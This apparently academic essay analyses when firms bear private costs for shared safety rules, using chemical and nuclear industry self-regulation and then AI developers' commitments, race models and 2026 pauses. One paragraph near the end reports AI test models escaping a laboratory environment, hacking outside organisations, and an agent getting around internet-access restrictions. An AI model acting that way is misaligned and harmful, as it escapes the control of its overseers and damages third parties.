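| 2 | −$0.5 million | $10.5 million |
| 3 | $4.75 million | $15.75 million |
| 4 | $10 million | $21 million |

The private cost of adopting the standard is $11 million in every row. An owner willing to give up $8 million for safety would adopt it if the private cost were only $6 million, but the lost sales make it too expensive for him.

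Customers who care about safety can have the opposite effect. If enough of them switch to a lone adopter to raise its sales by $5 million, its private cost falls to $1 million. A shared ethical conception then does lower the private cost, but the customers must share it and must know which firms are safer. Garvie and Panunzi (1997), in *Self-Regulation of Pollution*, model firms whose customers buy less the more they know about the industry's emissions. They compare codes that firms set individually with a code that an industry association sets for all its members to maximize industry profit. Such an association has no reason to prevent harm that costs its members nothing.

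### Five conditions for a cheap vote

A rule that makes all five firms adopt the standard is worth $10 million to each, so even a selfish firm would vote for it. A selfish firm might also pay for the lobbying alone, because it would make a net gain of $2 million from an $8 million campaign that was sure to succeed. No selfish valley resident would spend $5,000 on a campaign worth $400 to her. But supporting the rule is this attractive to a firm only under certain conditions.

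The rule has to bind all or most rivals, because a firm gains from it only if enough others pay too. If the rule binds four of the five firms, each of the four gains $4.75 million and the fifth gains $21 million. If it binds only three, each of those three loses half a million dollars. A pledge that took effect only once four firms had signed would prevent that loss.

Someone also has to enforce the rule, or the other firms may promise to pay and then not do so. A firm that secretly breaks the rule while its four rivals keep it saves $11 million. If inspectors catch half of all violators, the penalty has to exceed $22 million to deter this. Weak enforcement makes voting for the rule more expensive for an honest firm, which will pay while others cheat, but cheaper for a firm that plans to cheat. A unanimous vote for an unenforced rule is therefore poor evidence that the firms intend to keep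 it.

Outsiders must not be able to undercut the firms that comply. A national rule may bind all five firms but leave a foreign producer free to sell a cheaper and more dangerous product. If that producer takes $5 million in sales from each of the five, each firm's gain from the rule falls by half, and if the producer takes more than $10 million from each, all five have reason to oppose the rule.

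The argument that a vote has a low expected cost because it seldom decides the result fails in an industry with five firms, where each vote has a substantial chance of being decisive. Suppose one firm has old plants and would have to spend $26 million to meet the standard, for a net loss of $6 million under the rule. If each of the other four is as likely to vote for the rule as against it, the chance that they split two against two is 6/16, or 0.375, and the firm's expected cost of voting for the rule is $2.25 million. For a voter facing the same loss in an evenly divided electorate of a million, the expected cost would be about $4,800. The expressive payoff from supporting a good cause could easily outweigh $4,800, but it is seldom worth $2.25 million. If the rule needs unanimous consent, and each of the other four has a 90 percent chance of agreeing, the firm has a 66 percent chance of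 deciding the outcome. A firm that adopts the standard alone bears the full cost, because its own decision settles whether it pays.

Finally, the rule leaves every firm better off only if their stakes are similar. The firm with old plants loses because it has to spend more than the others, even though the rule treats them all alike. Firms usually know their own plants well, so a veil of uncertainty is unlikely to hide which of them will have old plants when the rule takes effect. They know much less about which of them will have the next accident, so they may find it easier to agree on sharing the cost of accidents than on rebuilding plants. Unequal stakes can also lead a firm to support the rule for reasons that have little to do with safety. A firm that has already adopted the standard alone gains $21 million if the rule makes its four rivals follow.

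A small group of firms can thus meet every condition except having little say in the outcome. Supporting the rule can still cost them little because it makes everyone pay, but their managers can't count on expressing their convictions by voting for it at almost no cost.

### Whether a firm can hold an ethical conception

Peter French argued in "The Corporation as a Moral Person" (1979) that a company has intentions of its own because it has procedures that turn the decisions of individuals into decisions of the company. Christian List and Philip Pettit showed in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group's judgements can differ from those of most of its members. Suppose three directors agree that the firm should adopt the safety standard only if it is both effective and affordable. One thinks it is both, another thinks it is effective but too expensive, and the third thinks it is affordable but ineffective.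 If the board votes on each question separately, a majority will answer yes to both, and the firm will adopt a standard that two of its three directors oppose.

These arguments give some reason to hold a firm responsible for what it does, but they don't show that it can feel guilt or enjoy having done right, the motives that lead a valley resident to bear a private cost. In a firm, only the owners, managers and employees could have such motives, and they lose different amounts when the firm adopts the standard.

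A sole owner who adopts the standard alone loses the whole $11 million. A shareholder with a millionth of the firm loses $11. If the standard also prevents $30 million of harm to the public, she may favour it even after counting her fellow shareholders' losses in full. Her own loss is small because she owns so little of the firm, and it would be just as small if her vote were certain to decide the matter. The market for shares limits this argument. A buyer who cares only about profit could take over the firm, drop the standard and save $11 million a year if the cost recurs annually.

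Managers spend other people's money, much as judges make rulings that mostly affect other people. If a chief executive's bonus falls by 1 percent of any lost profit, being the only firm to adopt the standard costs her $110,000 and the owners $10.89 million. Milton Friedman objected in 1970 that an executive who spends profits on social causes in effect taxes the owners without their consent. Owners can dismiss her for it, and rivals can take the firm's customers, so managers are freest to act on their convictions where the firm faces little competition and its owners do not watch them closely.

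An employee who signs an open letter asking the firm to adopt the standard is closer to a voter than the firm is. Suppose she is one of a thousand employees, adoption would cut her bonus by $1,000, and her signature has a one in a thousand chance of changing the decision. Signing then has an expected cost to her of $1, which a modest wish to take a stand could outweigh. The firm would lose $11 million by adopting the standard, so it can refuse a request that nearly all its employees sincerely support.

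An open letter also differs from a secret ballot because managers can see who signed it. If signing gives the employee a 1 percent chance of losing a promotion worth $20,000, that risk costs her another $200 whether or not the letter succeeds. The risk may shrink as more colleagues sign, since a firm can't easily punish everyone.

The employees' shared conviction can change the firm's decision if they would really resign. If replacing them would cost $6 million, adopting the standard avoids that expense, so the firm's private cost of adopting it falls from $11 million to $5 million.

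### Paying the preacher

Firms may also have a selfish reason to support institutions that encourage good conduct, or to "pay the preacher", as Buchanan put it. He described the firm as a "moral community" to the extent that its members identify with it instead of seeing themselves as isolated individuals.

Carden and colleagues combine these ideas to argue that people may free ride on preaching in society at large, but a firm that persuades its own employees not to shirk keeps much of the gain through higher output and less supervision. They count good management and a strong company culture as forms of preaching, and they also point to coal companies in West Virginia that built churches for their workers and paid preachers.

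This explains why a firm would want diligent employees, but not why it would want employees who care about outsiders. The loyalty that makes an employee work hard might also lead her to keep quiet about a leak that could embarrass the firm.

Preaching to other firms has a different weakness, because a selfish firm also has reason to do it. In the five-firm example, a firm gains $5.25 million from each rival that adopts the standard ($4 million in safety and $1.25 million in sales), whether or not it adopts the standard itself. A selfish firm would therefore pay up to $21 million to convert its four rivals and still keep its own old equipment. An industry association that only preaches may attract enthusiastic members who don't adopt the standard themselves.

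### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry provides a test of this problem. Its trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created the Responsible Care programme in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. Most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so a good reputation was a public good for the whole industry. Nash, who studied such programmes, observes that trade associations have regulated their members' environmental conduct only in industries that the public distrusts or considers unsafe.

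Every member of the association had to adopt Responsible Care, which set out more than a hundred management practices. But firms chose their own targets and assessed their own progress, and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". One reason for the lack of expulsions was that antitrust law limits how far competitors may punish one another.

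In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) tested whether members became cleaner faster than other firms. They used government data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms, and weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. For each year, they estimated how much each plant would normally emit given its size and type, and compared this with its actual emissions. They averaged the results for each firm.

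Large firms, well-known firms and firms that specialised in chemicals were more likely to be members, as one would expect if they had the most to gain from a better reputation. But members also tended to emit more than non-members with plants of similar size and type. After 1990, members' performance relative to the rest of the industry improved more slowly than that of non-members, by 0.045 a year on a scale where annual changes had a standard deviation of about 0.4.

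When King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Few firms joined or left during those years, so this was a weak test of how membership affected a given firm. The results are therefore better evidence that the programme failed to speed up its members' improvement than that it slowed it. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, or improved in ways the data didn't cover, such as preventing accidents.

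King and Lenox suggest that the programme gave dirty firms a "smoke screen". Outsiders could see that a firm belonged to Responsible Care but not how hard it was trying. If every firm in the five-firm example could use a label this way, the label would also remove any reward customers might give a safer supplier.

They also found that non-members' annual rate of emissions reduction rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rate rose by only about 2 points. This finding is harder to interpret, because the programme may have turned public attention towards firms outside it. If so, it caused some of the non-members' reductions, and comparing members with non-members understates its benefit.

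Barnett and King found that accidents in the American chemical industry did less harm to other firms after the industry set up Responsible Care. Together, the two studies suggest that the program may have protected the industry's reputation without making its members cleaner any faster. King and Lenox point out that a chemical association differs from a fishing community. Overfishing harms fishermen directly, but pollution harms a chemical company mainly through the industry's reputation, which the association can try to improve without reducing pollution. Its members can therefore share a sincere interest in that reputation without sharing the public's interest in clean air.

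Answering the study in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative said that a new management system had since replaced the programme's old codes and that a mandatory security programme now included third-party checks. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, an article for the Tuck School of Business, King argued that effective schemes need both impartial checks and pressure from government or campaigning organisations. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Policing pollution*, which examined Responsible Care in Australia, similarly suggested that most firms' willingness to comply may depend on coercing the minority who free ride. Firms whose managers are conditional cooperators would behave this way, but a selfish firm would itself have to be coerced.

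### The nuclear operators' institute

The American nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant. Its members had good reason to care about one another's safety, because another serious accident could turn the public and the government against every plant. Joseph Rees called his study of the institute *Hostages of Each Other*, and the chairman of one member company told Claims Journal (2010) that the industry knows "we sink or swim together".

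INPO inspects each plant with teams that include experts from other companies. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*, it inspected 104 reactors at 66 sites every two years. The reports are confidential, but chief executives have to attend a meeting where those with poorly performing plants answer to the others. Their peers can embarrass them with little effort, as Brennan and Pettit's account of esteem would predict, and know from the inspections whom to blame.

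Members also face material penalties. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) explains that the industry's mutual insurer can read the inspection reports, and suspension from the institute would make it harder for a company to get insurance. INPO has never suspended a member. According to King and Lenox, it twice gave its assessment of a plant to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

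The table compares Responsible Care in the 1990s, as King and Lenox describe it, with INPO as it was in 2007. The chances of deciding a vote are calculated as if members were evenly divided.

| Condition | Responsible Care | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| The rule binds every rival | No, only about 160 of some 1,500 firms | Yes, all 27 operators belonged |
| Someone enforces it | Firms assessed themselves | Inspections, backed by an insurer and a regulator |
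| Outsiders can't undercut it | Non-members sold similar products | No company could run a reactor outside the institute without difficulty |
| Each firm has little say | About a 6 percent chance of deciding a vote | About a 15 percent chance |
| Stakes are similar | Some sectors pollute far more than others | Every member ran reactors |

INPO met more of the conditions, and its record looks better. In the early 1980s, a typical plant ran at 63 percent of capacity and shut down automatically six times a year. By 2007, the median plant ran at more than 91 percent, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns in a year. Workers' collective radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents had fallen to about a seventh of their earlier levels.

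These figures come from INPO itself, and they can't show how much of the improvement it caused, because every operator belonged and there were no non-members to compare them with. Federal regulation and growing experience may also have made plants safer. Companies had a selfish reason to improve as well, since a plant that runs more of the time earns more. A simple before-and-after comparison would make Responsible Care look successful too, because the chemical industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half between 1987 and 1996.

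People also disagree about why INPO worked. Claims Journal reported that the key was chief executives' involvement and frank criticism in private, not federal authority or costly penalties. According to King and Lenox, Rees stressed that the industry had few companies, that regulation limited competition between them, and that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO never suspended a member, but that doesn't settle the matter, since a fully effective threat of suspension would never have to be carried out. Because the regulator could close the executives' plants, INPO's success can't show that criticism would have been enough without that threat.

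Competition may matter less than Rees thought. INPO reports that its members reaffirmed their commitment to sharing safety information after deregulation had made some of them competitors. They had to keep prices, costs and the details of each plant's evaluation private. But an accident at a rival's plant could still hurt them more than they would gain from the rival's lost sales.

The presidential commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered a similar institute for offshore drilling. William Reilly, the commission's co-chairman, said that any such body would have to work alongside strong federal regulation. Oil companies bid against one another for drilling rights and sell in a world market, so even if an institute inspected every rig in American waters, its members would still compete with companies that drill elsewhere under weaker rules.

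## Shared safety commitments among AI developers

As with the nuclear operators, an accident at any of the companies that build the most capable AI systems could hurt them all. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta compete much harder than electricity companies do, and they don't need a licence like the one a reactor needs. A lower risk of catastrophe is a public good for these companies and for everybody else, but a company that slows down to reduce the risk may lose customers and its technical lead.

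### Guidelines and the paradox of voting

Early efforts to restrain AI development relied on voluntary guidelines, and by 2019 Anna Jobin and colleagues had found at least 84 documents that set out ethical principles for AI. In *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, LaCroix and Mohseni (2020) modelled when people would follow such principles. Their model divides 100 researchers into groups, such as laboratories. A researcher who follows a guideline must give up a fraction of what she has. If too few members of her group follow it, everyone in the group risks a loss, including those who complied.

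Suppose the expected loss is half of what each member has, and at least half the group must comply to prevent it. Suppose also that each of the other members has a 50 percent chance of complying. In a group of five, where three must comply, one researcher's choice determines whether the loss is prevented only if exactly two of the other four comply. The chance of that is 37.5 percent, so complying is worth up to about 19 percent of what she has. In a group of 20 it is worth up to about 9 percent, and in a group of a thousand up to about 1 percent.

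LaCroix and Mohseni compare this to the paradox of voting, the puzzle of why people vote when one vote hardly matters. The comparison is apt, but it concerns the effort of going to the polls, which a voter makes whatever the result. Tullock's voter pays the tax only if it passes, so when she has little influence, supporting it is unlikely to change what she pays. A researcher who follows a guideline bears the burden whether or not others follow it, and if her influence is small, she gets little in return. A company that keeps a voluntary safety commitment is in the researcher's position.

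In the model, cooperation is more likely when it requires little sacrifice, groups are small, few cooperators are needed and people think failure would be disastrous. LaCroix and Mohseni therefore recommend starting with modest agreements in small groups. That advice suits harms that stay within one company, because in their model each group suffers only from its own failure. A catastrophe at one AI company would also hurt people at companies that had taken every precaution. They also suggest that overstating the danger may do less harm than understating it. But people who discover the exaggeration may ignore the next warning.

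LaCroix and Mohseni assume that anyone who agrees to cooperate really does so, and their model has no penalties.

### Pledges with penalties

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two teams racing for a large prize. A team that ignores safety works faster but may cause a disaster that destroys all its gains. Suppose it works 1.5 times as fast and has a 60 percent chance of disaster. The average results per round of development, excluding the small profits and safety costs along the way, are as follows.

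| | If the other team is safe | If the other team is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| A safe team gets | 50 | 0 |
| An unsafe team gets | 60 | 30 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the chance of disaster were 70 percent, an unsafe team would get 45 against a safe one, making this an assurance problem. If the chance were 20 percent, two unsafe teams would get 60 each, which is more than two safe teams would each get.

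A penalty for all risk-taking would therefore suppress some risks that would benefit both teams. Han had found this problem in an earlier model, described in *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020). The later model instead lets teams pledge to be safe. A pledge binds only if both teams make it, and the penalty, which slows a team's work, applies only to teams that break the pledge. A team may openly refuse to pledge, but teams willing to pledge will then also ignore safety when racing against it.

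Han and colleagues simulated 100 teams that tended to copy whoever earned more. Pledges made safe conduct more common where the teams faced a dilemma, without discouraging mutually beneficial risks. But when punishing a cheat slowed the punisher equally, some teams made the pledge and broke it. Han and colleagues suggest damaging the cheat's public reputation instead. This would require little sacrifice, for the reasons Brennan and Pettit gave, provided that outsiders can detect the cheating.

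The model treats a disaster as a loss only to the team that caused it. If a disaster also harmed the public, a 20 percent chance of one could be far too high even though both teams gained by accepting it. The teams also have no ethical motives and only imitate success. The model therefore shows that conditional pledges with penalties can work without shared ethics, but not how much shared ethics would add. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) summarises later work on the same kind of race, which suggests that the conflict is milder, and regulation less necessary, when developers differ greatly in how many others they are connected to.

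### When one company slows down

Two papers from late 2026 model the speed of development directly. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) considers three companies that each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Going faster leaves less time for safety research. In Gan's main scenario, racing companies spend half their computing power this way. They take 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised the companies' joint profits would lengthen this period to 69 months and cut the risk to 6 percent.

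To explain the difference, Gan asks how much safer another month's delay must make the world before a company accepts it. The measure is cumulative hazard, which adds up the monthly risks. Under the common rule, a month's delay has to reduce it by only 0.25 percentage points, enough to make up for receiving profits a month later. A racing company requires a reduction of

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π ≈ 0.75 + 7.5 ≈ 8.3 percentage points.

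Here *N* is the number of companies, *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's lead improves a company's chance of winning the market, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. The first term is three times 0.25 because each company bears only a third of the industry losses its own speed causes. The second term is the advantage a company would give up to its rivals.

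If one company alone slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals slow down only a little, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule achieves. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed accomplishes little unless it binds everyone. But Gan's companies count only their own profits, and a fall of 18 percentage points would matter enormously to a company that cared about the people a catastrophe would harm.

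Another of Gan's calculations shows roughly what a moral motive could do. If each company fully counted the hazard that its own research creates for the industry, but still competed for the prize, the risk would fall to 33 percent. Gan doesn't describe this as an ethical motive, but a company would behave this way if it cared as much about its rivals' losses in a catastrophe as about its own. It would still lose the same lead by slowing down, so ethics would work here by giving it a stronger motive to slow down.

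These figures illustrate a scenario and don't measure the real risk. Gan chose the value of κ that would make companies race at the assumed speed, so the model isn't evidence that competition is that strong. When the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, competition for the prize explains, on average, less than half of the gap between racing and the common rule. The chance of catastrophe also rises with the number of racing companies, from 53 percent with two to 81 percent with four in the baseline contest.

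### When rivals can respond

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more hopeful about voluntary restraint, largely because the two firms in their model can change speed at any time in response to each other. In Gan's model, each company chooses one pace for the whole period, so none can speed up to punish a rival that breaks its word. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that safety research advances steadily and that a catastrophe becomes possible only when the leading firm gets ahead of that research.

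Let λ be the danger of racing, α the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and *g* the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. Restraint can last if λ is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β), and unrestrained racing can last if λ is at most (1 − *g*)α. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = ½, these limits are 0.5 and 1. If λ is between the two limits, either restraint or racing can last, as in the valley's assurance problem.

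Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which λ is 0.9 and one firm has a small lead. Suppose racing is worth $100 million to the leader. If it slows down while its rival keeps racing, and then races again once the rival has caught up, it gets about $98.5 million. If the rival also slows down after catching up, their formulas give the leader about $107 million.

Slowing down first costs the leader about $1.5 million if the rival doesn't respond, and leaves it better off if the rival does. The leader should slow down if it thinks the chance of a response is more than about 17 percent. A shared norm could make it that confident, which would lower its expected private cost without making it any less selfish. A contract or reliable knowledge of the rival's interests would do the same.

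Secrecy weakens this kind of cooperation. With *g* at one half, a firm that races unnoticed for a year gains a lead equal to six months of development at full speed. If its rival takes too long to notice, cheating may still benefit the firm even if the rival then races forever. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing independent evaluators inside companies, where they can see new systems before release. They also note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms cared about society's losses as well as their own.

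### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Some AI developers' safety commitments depend on what their rivals do. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any project that shared its values, cared about safety and came close to building human-level AI before OpenAI did. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. Google DeepMind said in its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework that whether it adopted some measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

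A conditional cooperator might write clauses like these, but so might a selfish company that wanted an excuse to stop cooperating. It matters who decides whether a rival has behaved badly enough to trigger the clause. OpenAI said it would confirm the change in risk and publicly acknowledge its adjustment, but it reserved that judgement for itself.

In 2023, Anthropic unilaterally promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A later version of the commitment allowed lower safeguards if a rival had already created a serious danger without equivalent protection. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

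GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, it recommends that developers whose systems pass certain levels of capability make a strong argument that those systems won't make catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic promises to promote these recommendations but not to follow them all regardless of what others do. Some were unilateral commitments in the earlier policy, so on those the company has moved from bearing a cost alone to supporting a general rule.

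Anthropic strengthened other parts of the policy. In April 2026, it authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, to request external reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Such reviews could make the company easier to trust, and they cost much less than a pause.

Competition is a simple explanation for why Anthropic dropped the pledge, and Gan's model shows why competitive pressure would be strong. But a company that cared only about profit might never have made the pledge, unless it expected the pledge to bring customers, employees or goodwill. Anthropic may have wanted industry-wide restraint as much as ever (its constitutional interest) while losing its interest in pausing alone (its compliance interest).

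Antitrust law is a further obstacle for companies that want to pause together. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) examines a proposal in which an outside auditor tests every company's models and all the companies pause some work if one model fails. A court might treat this as an agreement among competitors to restrict output, which antitrust law may forbid. This legal risk raises the private cost of a mutual pledge. A pause required by law would not break antitrust law, so even a conscientious company has a reason to ask for legislation.

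### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,386 by September. The signers asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted to be able to slow down if necessary, as Fortune (2026) reported, but did not promise to slow down themselves.

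Like the employee who asked her firm to adopt the safety standard, each signer gave up little, since one signature was unlikely to change the outcome. The number of signatures therefore doesn't measure how much the signers would give up for the cause. The signers also had little reason to fear their employers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

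The companies had more to lose from a slowdown, but even selfish companies could have endorsed the letter. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the signers acknowledged no company could risk slowing down alone. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that pacing development was "in everyone's interest" and that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording. If he was right, a company could support a general rule out of self-interest. Fudenberg and Koh also mention critics who warn that government intervention could protect established companies from new competitors.

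Developers who shared the aim of a safer pace still disagreed about how to achieve it. Days earlier, several companies had backed a letter in favour of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that Anthropic had not signed it. Amodei stressed the danger that authoritarian governments and criminals would misuse powerful models. In Gan's model, if every company published its discoveries at once, none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. But Gan adds that foreign rivals would receive the discoveries too. Vanberg and Buchanan would call this a disagreement between theories, which a shared concern for safety doesn't settle.

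### From the essay to the accord

In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei called for slower development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to admitting embedded evaluators and that Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic made its promise unilaterally. Altman's pledge looks like reciprocity, but a company might also match a rival's promise to avoid seeming less safe. If evaluators reveal secret racing quickly, they would support the kind of restraint that Fudenberg and Koh describe. However, a company gives up little by agreeing to admit evaluators until they find something it would rather hide.

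ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. Meta's chief scientist had signed the July letter, so even within one company, a conviction that many employees share may not become policy.

OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules that same month, according to Reuters. A mandatory rule would bind its rivals, so either a conscientious or a selfish company would have good reason to want one. OpenAI was also facing questions about a serious security failure, and a company in that position may hope to influence rules it expects anyway.

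Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Gan explains that each agreed to have internal safety controls, a team to check them, an independent outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, though its text raises the possibility of turning these steps into law. It sets no limit on speed.

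The accord does poorly on the conditions that make a general rule easy for a firm to support. It leaves out foreign developers and some domestic ones, and nobody can punish a signatory that falls short. With only six signatories, each has a large say in what they agree. Their stakes also differ, since a slowdown might protect a leading developer's position but would reduce Nvidia's chip sales. Signing was still easy because the accord requires so little, and the companies may have hoped to avoid stricter laws. The outside audits go beyond Responsible Care in the 1990s, when chemical companies assessed themselves, but the accord doesn't require signatories to publish the results.

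Audits could still reduce risk if they lead companies to do more safety research. In Gan's model, raising the share of computing power spent on safety from 5 to 25 percent cuts the risk from 75 to about 54 percent. The companies respond by racing faster, which cancels some of the benefit. With a 25 percent safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4 percent.

### The pauses of 2026

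The strongest evidence that developers will bear a cost alone is that they have paused work. OpenAI disclosed in July that two of its test models had escaped a laboratory environment and hacked another company, as 6abc reported in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks, according to its September post "Path to Astra", and delayed its largest planned training run until late August. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests, and announced in August that it had suspended some higher-risk training for several weeks. In September, the Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI was again pausing work on its most capable models, after an agent had got around restrictions on its internet access.

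The companies lost time during these pauses while their rivals could keep working, so some unilateral restraint is possible despite competition. But each pause followed a failure of the company's own systems. Suppose a pause costs $300 million, and another incident would cost $5 billion in lost customers, legal damages and new restrictions. A selfish company would pause if doing so lowered the chance of another incident by more than six percentage points.

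A company that also cared about outsiders would have reason to pause for longer. But observers cannot tell how long a selfish company would have paused, so they can infer little about motives from the length of these pauses. Stronger evidence of concern for outsiders would be a company stopping similar work because a rival had an accident, before it had any trouble itself, though it might only be learning from the rival's mistake.

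The table sets out the main commitments and the private motives that might also explain them.

| Commitment | What kind of act it was | A private motive that could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's earlier pledge to pause | Unilateral cost, if the pledge took effect | Reputation among customers and employees |
| Clauses about rivals in safety policies | Conditional pledge | Keeping a way out |
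| "Pacing the Frontier" | Support for a general rule | Relief from competition |
| Embedded evaluators | Unilateral promise that a rival matched | Reassuring customers and regulators |
| OpenAI's call for mandatory rules | Support for a general rule | Binding rivals and influencing the law |
| White House Accord | Joint voluntary pledge | Avoiding stricter laws |
| Pauses in training | Unilateral cost | Avoiding another expensive incident |

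### Shared norms or competition

Common norms plausibly made some of these commitments easier to make. Employees of rival companies took little personal risk when they signed together. When the heads of competing companies say publicly that they want a slower pace, each has somewhat more reason to expect the others to respond if it slows down first. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, even modest confidence in such a response is enough. Norms can also discourage carelessness, because skilled employees who share them may leave a company they consider reckless.

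However, public agreement is weaker evidence of a response than it seems, because an executive who intends to keep racing has good reason to praise restraint, especially if his praise persuades a rival to slow down. The matching promises on evaluators are more informative because outsiders may eventually be able to check them.

The case that competition decided the outcome rests on what the companies avoided promising. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause alone, OpenAI and Google DeepMind made some safeguards depend on their rivals, and the accord's signatories left one another free to move as fast as they liked. Support was widest for a letter that required almost nothing of its signers. Brennan and Buchanan would expect this pattern from people who care about the public good but care more about their own interests. Companies that didn't care about the public good but wanted to look responsible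 while giving up little would probably act the same way.

Commitments that slow a company down would better distinguish shared ethics from self-interest if the company had not had an accident of its own that could explain them. Even if embedded evaluators found that every developer kept to an agreed pace when it could profit by going faster, the reason might be fear of discovery. Shared ethics would be the better explanation if a company kept to that pace where the evaluators couldn't see.
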